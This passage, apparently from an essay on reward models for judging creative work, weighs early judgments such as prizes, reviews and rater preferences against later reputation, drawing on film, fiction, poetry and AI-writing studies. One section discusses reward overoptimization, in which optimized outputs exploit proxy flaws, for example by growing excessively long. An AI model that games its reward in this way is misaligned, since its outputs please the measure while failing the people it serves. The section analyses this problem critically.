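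This matters for any reward that aims at later reputation. A reward model tested on novels from 1980 can't have influenced their reputations, although publishers and prize juries did. Once its scores are used to decide which new novels people see, its later successes will be much harder to interpret. The mistargeting gap might even close because readers had grown up on the kind of book the model scored highly. Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between public and private predictions suggests a partial check. A developer could keep some scores secret, so that they have no effect on the books, and see whether those predictions also come true.

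Regular retraining is the usual response to changing data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model in use. But each round of retraining needs data from the previous round's deployment, so the label delay applies to every round. The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before. This assumption fits a canon poorly, because each generation inherits the last one's favorites, though researchers have extended the theory in many directions.

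### Optimizing a proxy too hard

A proxy can also fail without anyone in the audience changing their mind. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The toy model is fairly reassuring here, because with unlimited raters, stricter selection keeps improving the stories, though it also makes them more conventional. Tightening the selection from the top 1% to the top 0.01% raises the mean Q from 2.38 to 3.54 and lowers the mean N from −1.19 to −1.77.

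Real reward models are less reliable under pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the role of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimized language model outputs against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. When they simply generated n responses and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed the formula

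R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the original model's output, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (unrelated to the α and β above). The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, all the improvement has gone.

Gao and colleagues prove that normally distributed random noise can't cause such a reversal, because with that kind of noise a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. They think the main cause is that optimization takes the outputs outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, length may go with quality in ordinary answers, so the proxy learns to score long answers highly. It then gives high scores to enormously long ones that nobody wants. In the same way, a story-writing model might learn to put a vivid image in every sentence because raters like vivid images.

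Collecting fresh human choices during training reduces this damage because raters can object to the new outputs, but it only brings the reward model closer to its raters. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't capture the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. The gap between present raters and the later verdict is part of that mismatch.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, optimizing the measure further becomes useless, while in the strong form it does harm. Long-tailed discrepancies favor the strong form. If raters occasionally overrate a story by a huge amount, a search through millions of stories for the highest ratings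 will mostly find those overrated stories. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the harm also depends on how the error is related to the goal, and is greater when the worst works have the largest errors.

Developers usually limit the damage by restricting how far the trained model may move from the original. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting that distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that more data justifies more optimization. This is a sensible way to protect against a reward model's errors, but it does nothing for unfamiliar work, which the original model rarely produces.

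A measure can also do harm by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources in which people value several things and the AI system's objective includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which optimizing any such objective without limit makes people arbitrarily badly off, because the system can keep taking resources from whatever the objective omits. In a short story, the limited resource might be the reader's attention. If raters reward immediate charm and never reread, a system could keep sacrificing whatever makes a second reading worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people can do better if they can update the objective over time, but when only later judges notice what is missing, the first correction might not come for 25 years.

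## Prizes, reviews and later reputation in film, fiction and poetry

Early and late judgments of old works are both on record. In film, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has given an Oscar for best picture almost every year since 1929, and critics often make lists of the greatest films.

### Oscars and later lists

Ginsburgh assembled a sample of 559 films from 1950 to 1980. He included the films that the Academy and three other organizations had nominated or chosen as the best of their year, the five biggest earners of each year, and every film of the period on any of three "greatest films" lists from the late 1990s. The lists came from the American Film Institute, a website called Mr. Showbiz and the critic Leonard Maltin, and together include 77 of the 559 films.

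In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy did not choose the film that now ranks highest. For example, it did not nominate *Singin' in the Rain*, a 1952 film that is on all three lists. From that year's films it chose *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of them.

The Academy chose the later favorite 13 times in 31 years, far more often than chance would predict. The sample has about 18 films per year, so someone picking from it at random would have found the favorite about twice. Of the 31 Oscar winners, 20 (65%) are on at least one list, compared with 57 of the other 528 films (11%). The Academy's real advantage over chance was larger, because the sample includes every listed film but leaves out thousands of forgotten ones. The Golden Globes did worse than the Oscars. Only six of the 65 films that won a Golden Globe are on all three lists, compared with eight of the 31 Oscar winners,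 and 45 of the 65 are on none.

Ginsburgh also looked at what theaters paid to rent 368 of the films. In a statistical model that included both prizes and lists, winning an Oscar went with a bigger increase in rental payments than appearing on all three lists did (0.84 against 0.39 on a logarithmic scale). The Academy and the audiences of the day may have shared tastes that later list-makers partly dropped, or winning an Oscar may itself have increased ticket sales.

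Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, extended the comparison to 66 Oscar ceremonies and 15 lists, and measured a film's later standing by how many lists named it. *Vertigo* is on all 15, but the Academy didn't nominate it. *Gigi*, which won that year, is on one list.

The Academy first nominates films and then picks a winner, and it did fairly well at both steps. It nominated the later favorite in 41 of the 66 years. Studios released at least 200 films in a typical year, so a handful chosen at random would rarely have included that film. The Academy gave the later favorite the Oscar in 23 of those 41 years. There were always at least five nominees, so a random pick among them would have been right about eight times at most.

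Ginsburgh and Weyers are much more critical of the Academy, arguing that winners are often no better than other nominees and that it should honor all the nominees equally. They report that the average winner is on 3.94 lists, compared with 6.28 for nominees, but the second figure counts only the best nominee of each year, chosen with hindsight. Even an excellent jury's choices would average less than that. In their table, which allows a fairer comparison, winners from the 1945 to 1995 ceremonies appear on about 4.1 lists each and losing nominees on about 1.5.

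So the final vote picked out films that lasted, unless the Oscar itself kept them in view, which may well explain some of the gap. A developer who wanted labels from film prizes should still use nominations as well as wins, because 18 of the later favorites were nominated but lost.

### The Booker Prize

Literary juries look less impressive. Ginsburgh had no sales figures for the Booker Prize, founded in Britain in 1969, so he counted the editions of each winning and shortlisted novel published 11 to 20 years after the prize, assuming that readers would have forgotten the prize by then. Of 14 winners, three had more of these later editions than any shortlisted rival, two tied with the rival that had the most, and nine had fewer than at least one rival.

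This again compares the winner with the best of the losers. Ginsburgh and Weyers print the counts for each novel from 1969 to 1981. Ignoring ties, picking one title at random from each year's winners and shortlist would also have found the novel with the most later editions about three times. On this measure, the juries were hardly better than chance at finding the longest-lasting book. They did a little better on average, since winners averaged 4.1 later editions and the other shortlisted novels averaged 2.7.

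Neither result deserves much weight. The sample is tiny, and one edition may sell a hundred times as many copies as another. Publishers print the prize on the cover, so the prize may have led to some of the later editions. Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, the 1981 winner, also had seven editions to the nine of Ian McEwan's *The Comfort of Strangers*, which may have more to do with how popular McEwan became than with how anyone compares the two books. Because all of these novels had already impressed a jury, the study can't show whether shortlisted novels lasted better than the hundreds that no jury shortlisted, which is where an early judgment would probably be most useful.

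### Films that later films refer to

Another way to measure a film's standing is to see whether later films draw on it. The Internet Movie Database (IMDb) records which earlier films each film refers to, spoofs or shows clips from. *Raising Arizona* (1987), for example, is linked to *The Evil Dead* (1981) because the main characters of both drive an Oldsmobile Delta 88. In *Cross-evaluation of metrics to estimate the significance of creative works*, Wasserman, Zeng and Amaral (2015) used these links to build a network of 15,425 American films with 42,794 references between them.

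The study used the National Film Registry as the later verdict. The Registry is a list of films that the US Library of Congress preserves for their cultural, historical or aesthetic importance. A film must be at least ten years old to qualify, and the Registry held 625 films at the time.

Filmmakers refer most often to films from the year before, and references mostly decline as films get older, with a small bump at around 25 years. To interpret this pattern, Wasserman and colleagues shuffled the references by computer, keeping the number that each film made and received. In one version they shuffled freely, and in another they favored short gaps between films. The real data matched the short-gap version for gaps of 2 to 18 years and the free version for gaps of more than 22 years.

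Filmmakers apparently refer to recent films partly because they are recent. That advantage is gone after about 25 years, so later references must have other causes. *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* disappointed at the box office in 1971 and got no references in its first four years, but it has 52 from 25 or more years after its release.

Wasserman and colleagues call these "long-gap citations" and found that they predict Registry membership well. The table shows how well each measure separates Registry films from the rest. Each number is the average probability of membership that a statistical model gives Registry films, minus the average it gives all other films, so 0.26 means a difference of 26 percentage points.

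| Measure | Films with data | Ignoring missing data | Correcting for missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Ebert's star rating | 24% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Metacritic score | 13% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| IMDb users' average rating | 96% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Number of IMDb votes | 96% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All citations by other films | 100% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Long-gap citations | 100% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The figure for long-gap citations covers films up to 1986, because later films were too recent to have any. The other figures cover films up to 2003.

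Metacritic, a website that averages critics' reviews, seems to do best largely because of which films have a score. Fewer than 15% of films released before 1995 have one, and those that do are more likely to be classics that distributors re-released, which critics naturally rated highly. Merely having a score is therefore a sign of later esteem for an old film, and the reviews behind it may have been written decades after the film came out. Adjusting for a film's estimated chance of having a score, given its year and genre, lowers Metacritic's figure from 0.27 to 0.06.

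The exact size of that drop is uncertain, since year and genre can't capture everything that makes a distributor revive a film. Critics also do better on other tests. A randomly chosen film in the Registry outranks a randomly chosen film outside it 93% of the time on Metacritic scores and 88% of the time on long-gap citations. Among 766 films with complete data, the two measures were about equally important in one analysis, while in another, removing long-gap citations hurt the predictions about twice as much as removing Metacritic scores.

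The bigger problem for someone designing a reward is that most of these measures arrive late. The IMDb data date from around 2012, even for films of the 1930s, and a long-gap citation by definition comes at least 25 years after the film it cites. Some of the measures came after the verdict they are supposed to predict. *Star Wars* (1977), for example, entered the Registry in 1989, when no film could yet have referred to it across a gap of 25 years. The study mainly shows that several later judgments agree with one another. Long-gap citations are therefore a promising source of labels for old films, including those that few critics reviewed, but they can't score new ones.

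Long-gap citations can also reward a single memorable scene. Of the references to *The Seven Year Itch* that carry a description, 55% are to the scene in which Marilyn Monroe's dress blows up. For *Bride of Frankenstein*, 71% are to the film in general or its title character. A model trained to earn long-gap citations might learn to write one memorable scene and neglect the rest of the film.

### A century of poetry reviews

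The best evidence that standards change slowly comes from poetry. *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige* (Underwood and Sellers, 2016) compares 360 volumes of English-language verse from 1820–1919 that drew attention from 14 selective British and American periodicals with 360 chosen at random from a large digital library, excluding authors already in the first group.

They then trained a simple model to tell the groups apart using only how often 3,200 common words appeared in each volume, with no information about word order, rhyme or meter. They tested it on each author's books after training it only on other authors' books, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing an author's habits. It was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Graduate students and professors who tried the same task got 64% right, although they saw only single pages.

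The model rated volumes higher when their language was concrete and their tone rather bleak. Words like "hollow" and "blank" raised a volume's chances, while "homes" and "valour" lowered them. Religious and patriotic poems full of uplifting sentiments about what "we" share ranked lowest.

Underwood and Sellers found that one set of word weights worked for both Byron in 1821 and T. S. Eliot in 1917. They had expected to need a new model every twenty years, because literary historians describe at least one revolution in poetry during this period. Models trained on a single quarter century averaged about 76.8% accuracy across the hundred years.

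Even the changes went in a predictable direction. Poetry in general gradually used more of the words that had distinguished reviewed volumes, so a book had to be darker and more concrete to stand out. A model trained on poems from 1845–69 therefore rated poems from the 1870s as more likely to be reviewed than those in its training data. This is nearly the opposite of Jun Li's Salon Effect, in which a model of present taste gives low scores to future art.

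It isn't clear why this happened. Underwood and Sellers suggest that poets may have imitated prominent work and slightly exaggerated it, or that readers may have formed their taste by contrasting the newest work with an embarrassing past. If imitation was the main cause, early prestige helped create the later standard, and the agreement between periods is weaker evidence that anyone was detecting quality.

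*Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change* (2024) proposes a measure of this kind of drift and applies it to 8,918 works of fiction from 1890 to 2000, among other texts. It takes how much a text differs from earlier texts and subtracts how much it differs from later ones. A high result, called precocity, means that the text looks later than others published in the same year. A text can't be scored until the later texts exist, so the measure has the usual label delay.

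However, the poetry study has a large gap because it measures only whether a periodical reviewed a book, and a savage review counts as much as a glowing one. By that standard *Olympia* was a success in 1865, when critics called it putrefied. The model may therefore be good at telling ambitious poetry from sentimental verse, but that doesn't mean it could rank two ambitious poets. Underwood and Sellers also recorded whether reviewers liked a book, when this was clear, and found only a weak, though statistically significant, correlation between the reviewers' opinions and the model's predictions. Ranking ambitious works is harder for a reward model, and most of the famous reversals probably happened among such works.

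The 79% figure also needs some adjustment because the model probably picked up nationality to some extent. The digital library draws mostly on American collections, so the random group has too many obscure Americans, and the model is more accurate for American and Canadian writers (83.5%) than for British and Irish ones (74.7%). Its accuracy was only 66.7% for the period before 1840, which suggests that reviewers of the 1820s and 1830s agreed less about what deserved attention. Both the training and test labels come from nineteenth- and early twentieth-century periodicals, so the study doesn't directly test the model against judgments made a hundred years later.

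### Predicting attention and predicting praise

*Finding the great divide* (Underwood, 2017) reports about 72.5% accuracy in separating fiction of 1850–1949 that elite magazines reviewed from other fiction of the period. Underwood also found that sales and prestige were fairly closely related in 1850–74 but much less so by 1925–49, when Agatha Christie and Mickey Spillane sold enormous numbers of books without much critical prestige. A developer who inferred from Victorian data that popular books are also respected would have been wrong by the 1930s.

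Brottrager, Stahl and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Predicting Literary Reception*, treated attention and praise separately. They gathered 605 English and 547 German works of fiction published between 1688 and 1914, along with 475 reviews and ten catalogs from circulating libraries, which lent books to paying readers. They then tried to predict each work's reception from its text alone. The accuracy figures below give equal weight to the two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

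| What the model had to predict | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a journal reviewed it | 79% | 64% |
| Whether a library catalog listed it | 62% | 54% |
| How positive the reviews were (correlation) | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The model predicted fairly well which English books reviewers would notice, but hardly predicted which ones they would like. This fits the poetry result. However, the labels for whether a review was favorable were poor. Historical reviewers often criticized books politely, and a standard program identified only eight of 15 negative English reviews in a trial set. Brottrager and colleagues built a replacement that identified 12 of those, but only nine of 15 positive reviews. After filtering, the English data had only 15 novels with clearly negative reviews.

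The result may also be weak because a single review mostly reflects one reader. *Are some books better than others?* (2025) questions whether reviews and committee scores are reliable enough for a model to predict. It contrasts the view that a book's quality exists only for an individual reader with the view that one can measure it in general, perhaps by averaging many people's opinions. Brottrager and colleagues had only 254 reviews for 197 English books, so they had few opinions to average for each book.

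The researchers did not test whether well-reviewed novels entered the canon more often, though their data nearly allow it and the study would be very useful. They report that an earlier paper of theirs had only limited success in predicting canon status from the text. They conclude that both kinds of reputation depend mainly on how people select and interpret books, and less on measurable features of the text. This may be right, but a weak prediction can also mean that they measured the wrong features. Theirs included punctuation, sentence length and how far a text's vocabulary differs from that of other books, and such measures could easily miss whatever makes people reread a novel.

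Recent studies of text features give similar results. *Serialization and the Character-System* (2026) measures how far French novels of 1800–1940 concentrate on a few characters. Canonical novels score only 0.009 higher than others, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after accounting for novels by the same author (p = 0.26). *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) summarizes earlier studies that did find differences, including a small one in reading difficulty. It also reports that Lassen and colleagues found a bias toward men in models trained to recognize canonical novels. Such a bias isn't inevitable, since the poetry model was just as accurate for women as for men.

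### Bestsellers and revivals

Sales are the easiest early judgment to collect, and how well they predict later standing seems to vary by country. *Popularity/Prestige* (Porter, 2018) charts 1,406 authors, measuring popularity by ratings on the book website Goodreads and prestige by scholarly articles. None of the writers of the ten bestselling books in the United States in 1918 reaches the median for prestige, and four are almost forgotten. Stephen McKenna, who wrote one of the ten, *Sonia*, now has 45 ratings and one article.

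But there is no comparison group. Most authors who sold badly in 1918 have probably been forgotten too, so six out of ten still being remembered might be a very good rate.

Porter reports an argument by Hannah Walser that the canon of nineteenth-century British literature consists mainly of writers the public read at the time, such as Dickens and the Brontës. In the United States, twentieth-century critics chose the great writers of the nineteenth century and largely ignored what Americans had been buying. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* never sold out its first printing of 3,000 copies. If Walser is right, a reward trained on the choices of nineteenth-century readers would have predicted the later canon reasonably well in Britain but badly in the United States.

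Before 1970, Zora Neale Hurston's novels were out of print, and none had sold more than 5,000 copies. Scholars had published four articles about her. The novelist Alice Walker and others then revived her work, and by 2018 the number of articles had passed 700. Porter thinks classrooms account for much of her present readership. Like the rise of *Vertigo*, her revival could reflect better-informed readers, accumulated advantage or both.

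### Shared lists and lost works

The later verdicts in these studies are less independent than they look. Two of the 15 film lists in Ginsburgh and Weyers come from *Time Out* and two from Mr. Showbiz. Readers of the *Los Angeles Daily News* voted for films from a list of 400 that the American Film Institute had drawn up, and the Institute's own list is another of the 15. People who compile such lists have also usually read earlier ones. A film's appearance on 12 lists therefore doesn't represent 12 independent judgments, and a mistake in an early list could show up in all of them.

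The records also leave out works that nobody kept. Simon and Schuster rejected John Kennedy Toole's *A Confederacy of Dunces* in the 1960s. Toole died in 1969, and the novel won a Pulitzer Prize in 1981. We know about this error only because the manuscript survived and someone later published it. Even a large digital library contains only books that someone published and a library kept.

This probably makes early judges look better than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early judges accepted 50 and rejected 50 of the 100 works that later readers would have loved. If 90% of the accepted works survive but only 30% of the rejected ones, later readers will find 45 accepted works and 15 rejected ones. The early judges will seem to have recognized 75% of the good work when they recognized only half of it. A reward model trained on the surviving works would inherit the same error,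 and adding more lists or critics wouldn't recover the 40 lost works, 35 of which the early judges had rejected.

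## Experiments on taste, exposure and early judgment

Historical records can show that early and late judgments differ, but they rarely show why, because each work has only one history. Researchers can't observe how *Vertigo* would be regarded if French critics had ignored Hitchcock. In an experiment, they can change one thing, such as how often people see a picture or whether they know what others chose, and see whether the judgment changes.

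### Seeing a picture more often

In 2003 James Cutting published six studies of whether people like famous paintings partly because they have seen them often. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and it can occur even when people don't remember having seen the thing before.

Cutting started with the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich Impressionist painter who bought his friends' work when few others would. Caillebotte died in 1894 and left his pictures to the French state, which took 38 after years of negotiation and turned down the rest. Cutting matched each of 66 pictures from the collection with another by the same artist, of similar date, style and subject. He and an assistant then searched the libraries of Cornell University and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, and a few pictures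 appeared only twice.

The 166 undergraduates who looked at the pairs preferred the more often reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures. Their preference tended to be stronger when the difference in reproductions was bigger.

Exposure could explain why students preferred the more reproduced pictures, but so could quality, if publishers choose better pictures and students can see that they are better. Children aged six to nine chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. Cutting thinks this supports exposure, since the children had seen little Impressionist art. But Hume would have predicted the same result, because the children had no practice in looking at paintings.

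Cutting's classroom study is better evidence because he controlled the exposure himself. At the start of each of 21 lectures, he showed students a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. The pictures came from 51 pairs, and he showed the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the other once. At the class after the last of these lectures, 116 students chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time. Students from two years earlier, who had not seen the slides during lectures, had chosen it 57% of the time in the same pairs.

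That is a large change for a few seconds of viewing, and it suggests that calendars and book covers help keep a canon popular. But the extra viewings canceled the old preference without clearly reversing it. Both pictures in a pair were by the same admired artist, so the study can't show whether exposure would make people prefer a bad painting to a good one.

The pictures Caillebotte owned that now hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris appear about 50 times each in the Cornell books, and his others about 10 times. The undergraduates liked the Orsay pictures slightly more than the pictures they were paired with, and the others clearly less, but these differences disappeared once Cutting adjusted for the number of reproductions. The Orsay pictures may be reproduced more often because French officials made them famous by hanging them in public, or because the officials chose the better pictures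 from the bequest.

In their exposure experiment, Aaron Meskin and his colleagues compared Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom many critics despise, with the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, more than 100 students took part. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during classes, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked each painting.

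Meskin, Moore and colleagues report in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* that repeated viewing made the students like Kinkade's paintings less but had no such effect for Millais's. They conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value, and they propose a rough test, which is to look at a picture repeatedly and see whether you like it less.

They also say that they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art in a follow-up study, but dropped him because his pictures grew on them. This is a risky way to choose materials. If researchers remove every "bad" painter whose work seems better with repeated viewing, the painters who remain will confirm that bad art doesn't improve.

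In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replied that one bad artist can't represent all bad art. He wanted at least two good and two bad painters, all from the same period. Millais and Kinkade worked about a century apart, so the students may have been reacting to a difference in style.

Cutting readily accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art. He claims that exposure helps keep paintings in the canon, but that factors such as early purchases, museum bequests and publicity do more to put them there. He doesn't deny that quality matters, but he left it out of his theory because he didn't know how to measure it.

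Both results could be right. Exposure might decide which of two good Monets becomes famous without being enough to make a bad painting admired. If so, a canon would be a better guide to large differences in quality than to small ones, and a reward model trained on it should not learn much from pairs of works by the same master. Developers could also collect ratings after both the first and fifth viewings, which would take weeks instead of decades. But neither experiment tested whether a change in liking over a few weeks predicts a work's later reputation.

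### One set of songs in eight markets

Cutting's students chose pictures without knowing what anyone else had chosen. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how people choose when they do know. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants rated the songs they played and could download them.

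The website randomly assigned visitors to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Those in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the researchers could observe how the popularity of the same songs developed eight separate times.

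Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The outcomes were also less predictable. On average, a song's share of downloads differed by more percentage points between two worlds than between random halves of the independent group. In a second experiment, the website made the download counts more prominent by listing songs in order of popularity, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

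Different early choices produced different hits, as accumulated advantage predicts, but luck had limits. Salganik and his co-authors measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Their measure of quality is close to an ordinary RLHF reward because it records what present raters like when they judge alone. The experiment therefore can't show whether those raters overlook something that people would value later. But it shows that a reputation can depend partly on luck, which no reward model could predict from the work itself.

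A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits, and let 12,207 participants listen and download. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion didn't last across the market as a whole.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could recover from a bad start. Many people choose whatever is popular, but some choose what they think is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option can eventually take the lead. If this happens often, waiting longer should make a verdict more reliable. But the recovery requires enough independent-minded people, and they have to come across the neglected work.

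Early popularity can predict which song wins even when luck plays a large part. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, derived a rule for identifying the eventual winner early, and it had considerable success on data they hadn't used to build it. A reward based on early popularity could therefore do well in a backtest, where predictions are made using only the information available at a past date and scored against what happened later. But the reward might still mostly favor songs that had already been lucky. One could test for this by applying the rule in several worlds and checking whether it picks the same song in each.

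Salganik and his co-authors expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets than on their website, because real markets have advertisements, critics and a larger choice of songs. Participants could also take part only once, so the experiment did not measure whether they changed their minds about a song years later.

### When playing order changes a career

A real competition can come close to being an experiment if part of its procedure is random. The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium, one of the most demanding contests for pianists and violinists, randomly assigns the order in which musicians play. According to *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, each contest attracts about 85 pianists or 40 violinists from around the world.

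The order in which contestants perform seems to affect their ranking, though it shouldn't. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001), which covers the contests from 1956 to 1999, reports strong evidence of bias in the ranking process.

Pianists who score well go on to have more success, perhaps because juries recognize the best pianists or because a high rank itself brings opportunities. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the random order of performance in eleven consecutive competitions to separate these explanations. A lucky position affects a pianist's rank but is unrelated to talent. So if pianists who draw lucky positions have better careers on average, the rank itself must be helping them.

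Economists call the playing order an instrumental variable. As an invented example, suppose that a lucky position improves a pianist's rank by two places on average, and that pianists in lucky positions later make one more recording each than the others. Dividing one recording by two places gives an estimated benefit of half a recording per place. An earlier version of the real analysis, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), also found that high scores increase later success.

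The method assumes that playing order affects careers only through rank. That could be wrong if, say, more concert promoters attend on certain evenings. But if the assumption holds, part of the agreement between juries and later success comes from the juries' own influence on careers. Some of the Oscars' success at picking lasting films may have the same cause, though Ginsburgh had no random draw to test this.

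### Readers who don't know the author

Authors' names can influence readers, as prizes do. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without saying who wrote them. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes George Orwell's account of the results. Several students praised what Orwell called "spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes, and one compared it to Keats. Students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, and one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

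Donne's reputation was then at its height, and Orwell was sure that most of the students would have "fallen on their faces" at his name. The students may have been too inexperienced to see what was good about the sonnet, or readers who admired Donne may have been responding partly to his reputation. Orwell picked out the most startling comments, so his account doesn't show how common such opinions were. A better test would be to teach some of the students to read Donne's kind of verse, still without naming him, and see whether they changed their minds.

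Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran a similar test with machine-written poems in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5, now long obsolete, for short poems in the style of each poet and used the first five it produced for each.

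Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* reports an experiment in which 1,634 participants each read ten poems, half by a poet and half by a machine imitating that poet. Participants correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities. Those told nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the machine's. According to Nature Asia, participants who were told that a machine had written the poems rated them lower than those who were told a person had, regardless of the real author.

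About 90% of the participants said they read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery think that the machine's poems did well partly because they were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. A reward model trained on these ratings would have favored easy verse over work by poets whom later readers came to admire.

Davis agrees that ease explains the preference, but he objects to calling the poems indistinguishable. He found the machine's poems banal and technically narrow. He excluded one of the 50, meant to be in the style of Chaucer, because ChatGPT had copied it from *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 used four-line stanzas, and a simple rule based on stanza and rhyme scheme sorts both the machine's poems and the human ones with about 88% accuracy. He expects participants would have done very well if they had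 first seen a few examples of each kind.

He also thinks the choice of poets made the human poems look worse. Readers might have rated Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost higher, because they are less difficult. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in the original Middle English, which could easily baffle a modern reader. Porter and Machery also avoided the poets' best-known poems, so the later verdict on the poets may not apply to every poem in the test.

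Even so, the result is a reason for caution about untrained raters. Davis considers the real Whitman poem in one pair "incomparably the better poem", but says preferring the cheerful, shallow imitation may be perfectly reasonable. Someone with two minutes to spare may want something different from someone who plans to reread the poem for years.

### Expert and general readers of AI prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared trained and untrained readers. Graduates of leading American creative writing programs and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old. Then 28 readers with creative writing degrees and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI passages without knowing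 which was which.

In one condition, the models worked only from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage as better written. The first row is calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| How the AI was prepared | Trained readers | General readers |
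|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | about 27% | about 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's works | 58% | 70% |

The two groups leaned in opposite directions on the ordinary AI passages, so a developer could reverse the reward by hiring different people. The general readers had a clear average preference for the AI passages, even though they hardly agreed with each other on quality. Their agreement was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

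Fine-tuning also won over the trained readers. Before fine-tuning, they tended to reject passages that detection software could identify as AI-written, partly because the passages contained clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of these habits. This suggests that the readers had objected to particular faults in the writing, which training on admired books could fix.

Nobody knows which group's judgments are closer to those of readers in 2050. The trained readers agreed with each other more, but they may share the tastes of the programs they attended. They had also written the human passages, though none judged their own. Because the passages were short and imitated authors who were already recognized, the study can't show how either group would judge an unfamiliar style.

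### Judging an idea before and after the work

If early judges go wrong because they lack information, giving them more should change their minds. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested something close to this with research ideas. In an earlier study, experts had scored proposals for projects on language models and rated those from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than those from researchers.

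For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within topics they had chosen. They spent 103 hours on it on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers from a similar pool of experts then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores run from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas: before | after | AI ideas: before | after |
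|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas dropped significantly more in score than the human ones on all four measures. They also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score as a finished project.

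The reviewers' comments help explain the change. At the proposal stage, reviewers often had to assume that a method would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the work was done, reviewers could see whether the method had succeeded, and a reviewer of "Empathetic Cascading Networks" found that its method was not much better than simply prompting the model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier.

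Six of the AI's proposals called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the main result. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain it either, since reviewers gave both groups similar marks for code and for faithfulness to the original idea.

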